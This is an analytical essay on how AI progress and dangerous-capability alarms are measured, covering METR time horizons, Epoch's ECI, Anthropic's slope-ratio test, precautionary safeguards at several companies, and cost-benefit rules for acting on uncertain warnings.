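The revision was meant partly to deal with a shortage of long tasks. The number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Even the larger set soon proved too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that when a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results hardly differ from one level of ability to another.

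The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. At the doubling time METR had measured since 2023, that gap equals nearly 16 months of progress, but Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A speed-up between two such models would be detectable only if it were very large. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

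Adding longer tasks to the test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR eventually produced harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, on largely software tasks, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. There was no sign of the slowdown predicted in the forum post. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, a point included in the paper's full title.

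The old and new results come from different tasks, and the earlier one is very uncertain, so comparing them does not measure the speed of progress. An analyst who joined them could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed sharply, because going from 12 hours to 27 hours in about nine months implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. The same mistake could just as easily create an apparent speed-up.

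Doubling times are more reliable than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

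An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler gives an example that the published data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and progress would seem slower than it is.

The new trend also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those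 OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found.

A constant gap of that kind would not affect a slope ratio. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections did. If that continues, even a real speed-up on METR's tasks could be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking over research.

### The new ECI and a possible second speed-up

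In November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version. The formula linking capability, difficulty and score is the same, but the method now produces a distribution of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit with a range added afterwards. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

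Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it did not create or remove the 2024 bend in the trend.

The new method could also improve the acceleration test. An analyst could draw thousands of plausible sets of scores, calculate the slope ratio for each, and report how often it exceeds 2. The result would then reflect the uncertainty in the early models' scores. Correcting for a breakpoint chosen from the data would still require the same simulated steady records.

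The method remains weak for the newest models. It can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch changes it to 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula gives an expected score of 99.9% to a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.99% to one 44 points above it, a difference of 11 points. The full calculation balances many scores, so the effect on a model's ECI is much smaller than that, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) indicates that the choice of replacement score still matters. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, at the end of the record, where a new bend would first appear.

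Progress may already have sped up. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record. A line that starts from o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year reaches only about 167 by then. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up its own development, but caution that the score is "just one data point".

The next few releases could provide a fair test if analysts exclude Fable 5.2, whose high score raised the suspicion. If leading models arrive every two months and scatter by about 2 points around their trend, four new models, covering six months, would be enough to distinguish a doubled rate of 28 points a year from the present 14, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a detection rate of about 80%. This assumes that Epoch's benchmarks remain hard enough to separate those models and that nobody changes the starting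 date after seeing the scores.

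## Alarms that AI companies have used

AI companies have acted on uncertain warnings several times. A threshold here is a level of capability or speed of progress that a developer considers dangerous and has usually defined in advance. One warning came from a trend across a company's own models, and the others came from tests of a single model.

### A bend in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of that model, gives two ways to cross it. AI could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically speed up AI progress by automating the research, for example by doubling the pace. The fear is that better AI will build better AI ever faster, and Anthropic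 wants the threshold to trigger early in that feedback loop.

A trend line can show that progress has sped up, but not why, since extra staff or computing power would also speed it up. Anthropic therefore uses the trend mainly to rule out that the threshold has been crossed. If progress hasn't sped up, the company can be fairly sure that AI hasn't doubled its pace, and if it has, the company looks for the cause. This method could still miss a crossing, because slower growth in computing power could offset increased help from AI and leave the trend unchanged.

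Anthropic introduced this measure after an older one stopped working. The older measure was a set of research tasks, and Anthropic reasoned that a model that failed them could not be speeding up research much. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the human standard on nearly all of the tasks.

The new measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only Claude models that set a new company record count. Anthropic calculated the slope ratio three times, placing the break at each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview. The results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3:

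| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

### How one model can set the slope

Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the line after the break depends on a single new model.

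Suppose the earlier models lie on a line that rises by s points a year. A new model arrives T years after the last of them and scores e points above the line. Then

slope ratio = 1 + e/(sT)

Because T is in the denominator, the same jump gives a larger ratio when the new model arrives sooner. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, published later in April, put s at about 13.6 and e at about 5.8 for Mythos Preview. With those values:

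| Time since the last model on the line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.1 |
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The formula gives about 3.6 for the actual gap, close to Anthropic's 4.3, which comes from a different fit. Moving the break back 73 days to Opus 4.5 makes Opus 4.6 part of the later line. The ratio would then fall to about 1.9 if Opus 4.6 lay exactly on the old trend. The choice of starting point therefore determines whether the ratio is above or below 2.

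A ratio above 2 is also weak evidence when it rests on two models released so close together. In a later fit, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 95% range of 156.19 to 162.84, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the score for Opus 4.6 has a similar, independent error, a steady pace of progress would seem to have doubled about 17% of the time. But noise of this size probably doesn't explain the whole 5.8-point jump, which is more than three standard errors. Mythos Preview was probably better than the trend predicted, but the ratio doesn't show whether that was a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace.

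Anthropic also refitted the whole scale as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is the right kind of test, because past releases that weren't followed by a speed-up serve as negative cases. However, the card doesn't report the results, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The record is also very short. The old trend line has eight models, and an analyst who needs three to fit a line has only five left to test. Even if none of the five had triggered an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Epoch AI's similar alarm went off in 38% of simulated histories with steady progress.

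### The case for human research

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, although it gave external reviewers more information. The researchers also had an interest in taking credit for their own work.

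A second argument concerns productivity. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the average answer was about four times. Anthropic thinks this gain less than doubles overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

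The estimate that a 40-fold productivity gain would double overall progress matters more than the survey, which is weak evidence because it was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies that a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that it would multiply the pace by about 1.75. If he is right, and the same assumption holds, a gain of only about 5.6 times would double progress, and Anthropic would have been close to its threshold.

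Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it checked the positive claims. Nobody seems to have searched as hard for overlooked contributions.

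Its remaining argument is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is correct, but it also means the alarm is late by design. If Mythos Preview were the first model able to double the pace of research, the trend would not show the speedup until the models that Mythos Preview helped build came out.

Anthropic based its conclusion less on the slope than on daily use of the model, which it judged was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

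### Catching up with rivals

A company's trend can also bend upward because it is catching up with its competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares that model with others, Anthropic's February 2026 model scored 156 on the public ECI and OpenAI's March model scored 160. Drawing level would have given Anthropic a one-off gain of four points, about two thirds of the 5.8 by which Mythos Preview exceeded its trend. (Anthropic's scale differs from the public one, so this comparison is rough.)

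In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends comparing Claude models only with one another. This fits the test's purpose of finding out whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, since including rivals' models would mix in other companies' decisions. But this only justifies the choice of data. Anthropic catching up with its rivals would still be a harmless explanation for the bend.

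Mowshowitz attributes the jump to the model's larger size. If the jump came from a one-time increase in size or a one-time catch-up, progress should then continue at its old rate. If AI had started to speed up its own development, later models should move further and further from the old trend.

### What the next models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It placed Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the trend through the eight earlier models, within the usual scatter. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 confirms that both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the earlier trend.

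Opus 4.7 is only mild evidence against a lasting speed-up. Anthropic released it seven weeks after starting to use Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, so Mythos Preview could have had little influence on it. Opus 4.7 does make the jump look specific to the Mythos models, as one would expect if their size caused it.

Neither Opus model could lower the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new record. That rule makes sense for measuring the best available AI, but it prevents a weaker release from switching the alarm off. Including Opus 4.7 in the simple calculation above would have cut the ratio from about 3.6 to 2.3.

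Mythos 5 was a better test because it did set a record. These are the scores that Anthropic published:

| Model | Score | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 5.8 above |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.0 above |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | About as far above as Mythos Preview |

(The scores for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, which used a smaller set of 11 evaluations. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on that set.)

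Mythos 5 came about two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the gain would have been about 2.3 points. At double that rate it would have been 4.5, and at 67.4 points a year, the rate that produced the highest slope ratio, about 11. Anthropic concluded that its progress had shifted upward once and then continued at the old rate, which it considers inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

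The scores are too uncertain to support all of that conclusion. Mythos 5 has a 95% range of 157.32 to 165.39. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain could have been anything from a loss of 3 points to a rise of nearly 8. That excludes the fastest rate but not a doubling. (Both models took many of the same tests, so the true uncertainty about the gain may be smaller.)

The slope ratio can also stay high after a single jump in progress. If progress jumped once and then returned exactly to its old rate, the simple calculation, with the break still at Opus 4.6, would give a ratio of about 2.5 in June, and the alarm would still be on. A better test would fit a jump and a change of slope separately, but that needs more than two new models.

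Later models did little to settle the question at first. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than the version of Mythos 5 already on sale. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was well below the company's human researchers and that the model's ability to speed up research was in line with the existing trend.

The question reopened in November. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 four days later. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two names refer to the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Fable 5.2 is the model whose score on Epoch's public index suggested a possible second speed-up. *Fable and Mythos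 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes Anthropic's treatment of the research threshold under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for this risk.

It is still unclear whether the April alarm was false. Mythos Preview scored above the trend, and Anthropic never withdrew that finding. But by June, progress had not kept up the fastest pace implied by the slope ratios. Most of the evidence on whether AI caused any of the jump is private, and one more high score in November isn't enough to tell whether a faster trend has begun.

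### Tests of a single model

Most of the alarms that companies have acted on came from tests of a single new model. Companies can at least see whether a trend continues, but when they test one model, they have to decide what the result would mean outside the laboratory.

The first well-known case was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first, because the full model wrote so well that the company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had not established that anyone could do serious harm with the model, and said it was not sure it had made the right decision. It released larger versions over the next nine months. In August, two outside researchers published their own copy of the full-size model. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen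 no strong evidence of misuse.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was highly reasonable at the time. Both can be true, because a precaution against a 5% risk will turn out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20 even if the estimate is correct.

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included tighter protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A series of biology tests prompted the decision. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4. It adopted the safeguards without having established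 that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

A year later the answer was only slightly clearer. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the relevant threshold, which is giving serious help with a known weapon to someone with a basic technical background. The card describes the results as consistent with such help. For Mythos 5, Anthropic assumed that the model had passed the threshold unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had this capability. These later findings make the 2025 precaution look prudent, but they concern much stronger models and can't show whether Opus 4 itself had passed the threshold.

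OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that it expected its coming models to reach that level. It said the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence ChatGPT agent could provide such help. In August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating with the same caveat, so the second rating did not confirm the first.

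Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. To allow for uncertainty, its tests also have alert thresholds, which a model is supposed to reach first. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model was below the critical level, but planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and DeepMind again judged that the model was below the critical level.

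An alert that warns of the critical level is correct only if the model later reaches that level. If Gemini reaches it two years after the first alert, some people will call the alert early and others false. Which is right depends on how much warning DeepMind wanted, and the company would need to state that in advance.

Mythos Preview also set off an alarm about cyberattacks, and the evidence for it was much stronger. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An outside tester reported that it was the first model to complete one of its simulated attacks on a computer network. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic stressed that its formal safety policy did not require this.

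Here the company could check the danger directly, because researchers can test on their own computers whether a flaw in a program can be exploited. In biology that is much harder. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 was near a higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapon. In one exercise on a plant disease, pairs of non-specialist biologists using the model outperformed pairs of specialists. But Anthropic couldn't test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

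The tests can also mislead. In one, a model has to design DNA that gets past suppliers' checks on orders. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, and the generally stronger Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic concluded that its grading program had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not use this test to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but a company that did would have missed an alarm because of a software error.

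### How safeguards hide the answer

After a company adds safeguards, the absence of an attack is no longer much evidence that the model was harmless, because the safeguards may have prevented one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could seriously help someone build a weapon. If it can, and the company releases it without safeguards, there is a 50% chance of a visible incident within a year. After a year with no incident, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 18%. Now suppose that safeguards prevent 95% of those incidents. After a year with no incident, the probability falls only to 29.5%, so the company has learned almost nothing.

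Most of these precautionary alarms don't belong in the false-alarm rate, because nobody knows whether there was anything to warn of, and so they can't be counted as negative cases. GPT-2 is unusual because OpenAI eventually released the full model and could see what happened. Even so, the delay in release gave people time to prepare, which may have prevented some misuse.

Du Plessis and colleagues distinguish between mitigation, which tries to prevent the event, and adaptation, which prepares for it. Raising a town's houses on stilts is adaptation, and residents can still see whether the river floods. Stockpiling vaccines and repairing software are also adaptation, because people can still observe whether attackers try to use AI. Filters inside the model are mitigation, and they make it harder to tell whether the warning was correct.

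A company can still learn something by testing a version of the model without safeguards under controlled conditions, but it has less reason to pay for those tests once it applies the safeguards by default. Anthropic says it prioritized improving its tests for the higher biological threshold over those for the lower one, because it already protects new models against the lower risk. That is a sensible use of money, but it reduces the chance that anyone will find out whether the first alarm was right.

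By that stage the alarm has also become a standing rule. If every leading model triggers the same safeguards, the alarm no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. The safeguards may still be worth having, for the same reason people wear seat belts on every journey.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

The earlier point that a cheap precaution needs less certainty can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability of harm if a company does nothing, L the loss that a response would avert, and C the cost of the response. Doing nothing loses pL on average, and responding costs C. If the response works, the company should act when

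p > C/L

A filter that costs 1% as much as the loss it would avert is worth having if the probability of harm is above 1%. Stopping development might cost half as much as the loss, and would then be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify a filter but not a halt. If a response would prevent only part of the harm, L, the loss averted, includes only that part.

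This explains why "we could not rule it out" was a good enough reason for ASL-3, though it would be a poor one for banning a model. It also suggests a use for weak alarms such as the slope ratio. After an alarm like Epoch's, the chance of a doubling may be only 21%, but that could still justify closer monitoring or an outside review, if probably not a long halt.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can also damage trust. Du Plessis and colleagues count the lost credibility of the warning system among the costs of acting needlessly. If K is that cost, which arises only when the alarm turns out to be false, the rule becomes

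p > (C + K)/(L + K)

To estimate K, suppose that a false alarm makes people 10% less likely to respond to the next real warning, and that there is a 50% chance of such a warning. If the next loss would be as large as this one, K is 5% of L. The table shows how much this changes the probability needed:

| Cost of response as a share of the loss averted | Probability needed, ignoring credibility | Probability needed with credibility included |
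|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |

Lost credibility (K) matters most for cheap responses. But when a company installs a filter, K is probably much less than 5% of the loss, because few people notice the filter and most of those who do will never learn whether it was necessary. A public call to stop AI development is far more visible, and people will remember it if the predicted harm doesn't occur.

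The wording of a warning also affects how much trust a company loses if the model proves harmless. People have good reason to trust a company less if it announced that the model was dangerous, but if it gave a 10% chance of danger, they should have expected a harmless model. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore protecting their credibility, as well as being honest, when they stated what they had not established. Du Plessis and colleagues also recommend explaining uncertainty openly, and cite an argument that appeals to the precautionary principle can undermine trust in science. But even a carefully worded warning will become less convincing if a company repeats it for every model and never reports what it learned.

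Missed alarms also destroy trust, because a company that dismisses a real danger will find it hard to persuade anyone that its next model is safe. Counting this loss of trust along with the harm averted lowers the probability of danger needed to justify acting. Someone who worries only about false alarms will therefore wait too long.

### Warnings with a time limit

The probability in this rule needs a time limit, as Du Plessis and colleagues require of any warning, but companies often leave it out. The period must also match the length of the response. Suppose there is a 30% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold in the next five years, with the same risk each year. The chance for any one year is about 7%. If a one-year halt costs 10% as much as the loss it would avert in that year, the 30% figure seems to justify it, but the relevant chance is the 7% for that year, which is too low.

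Anthropic could have turned its slope ratio into a testable warning. At double the old pace, its record score would rise by about 27 points within a year of Mythos Preview, compared with about 14 at the old pace. The company could have published both projections in April 2026 and said what it would do if the higher one proved correct. Instead it wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue, a statement that no later result can contradict.

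Mythos Preview is a rough example of how much lead time a decision needs. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review before wide internal use began on 24 February, and it announced restricted access 42 days later. A law or an international agreement would take far longer than one company's decision about its own product, so governments need much earlier warnings than companies do. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest issuing the most important information quickly, then a fuller assessment.

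They also say a decision-maker needs to know the possible futures, the available actions, and the costs and benefits of each. All three are easier to know for the near future, so warnings given further ahead are less reliable, even when governments need them most. According to research they cite, uncertainty about where a threshold lies also makes cooperation harder. AI companies that disagree about whether a threshold is near may find it hard to agree on a joint pause.

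People who agree on the size of a danger can still disagree about when to act, because delay and harm affect them differently. If a company pays the full cost of a delay but would suffer only a tenth of the harm it prevents, the company's break-even probability is ten times society's, so a delay that is worthwhile for the public at a 3% chance of harm is worthwhile for the company only at 30%. For this reason, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend giving each user of a warning system a different cut-off. For AI, this is an argument for letting someone other than the developer see the test results and decide what action they justify.
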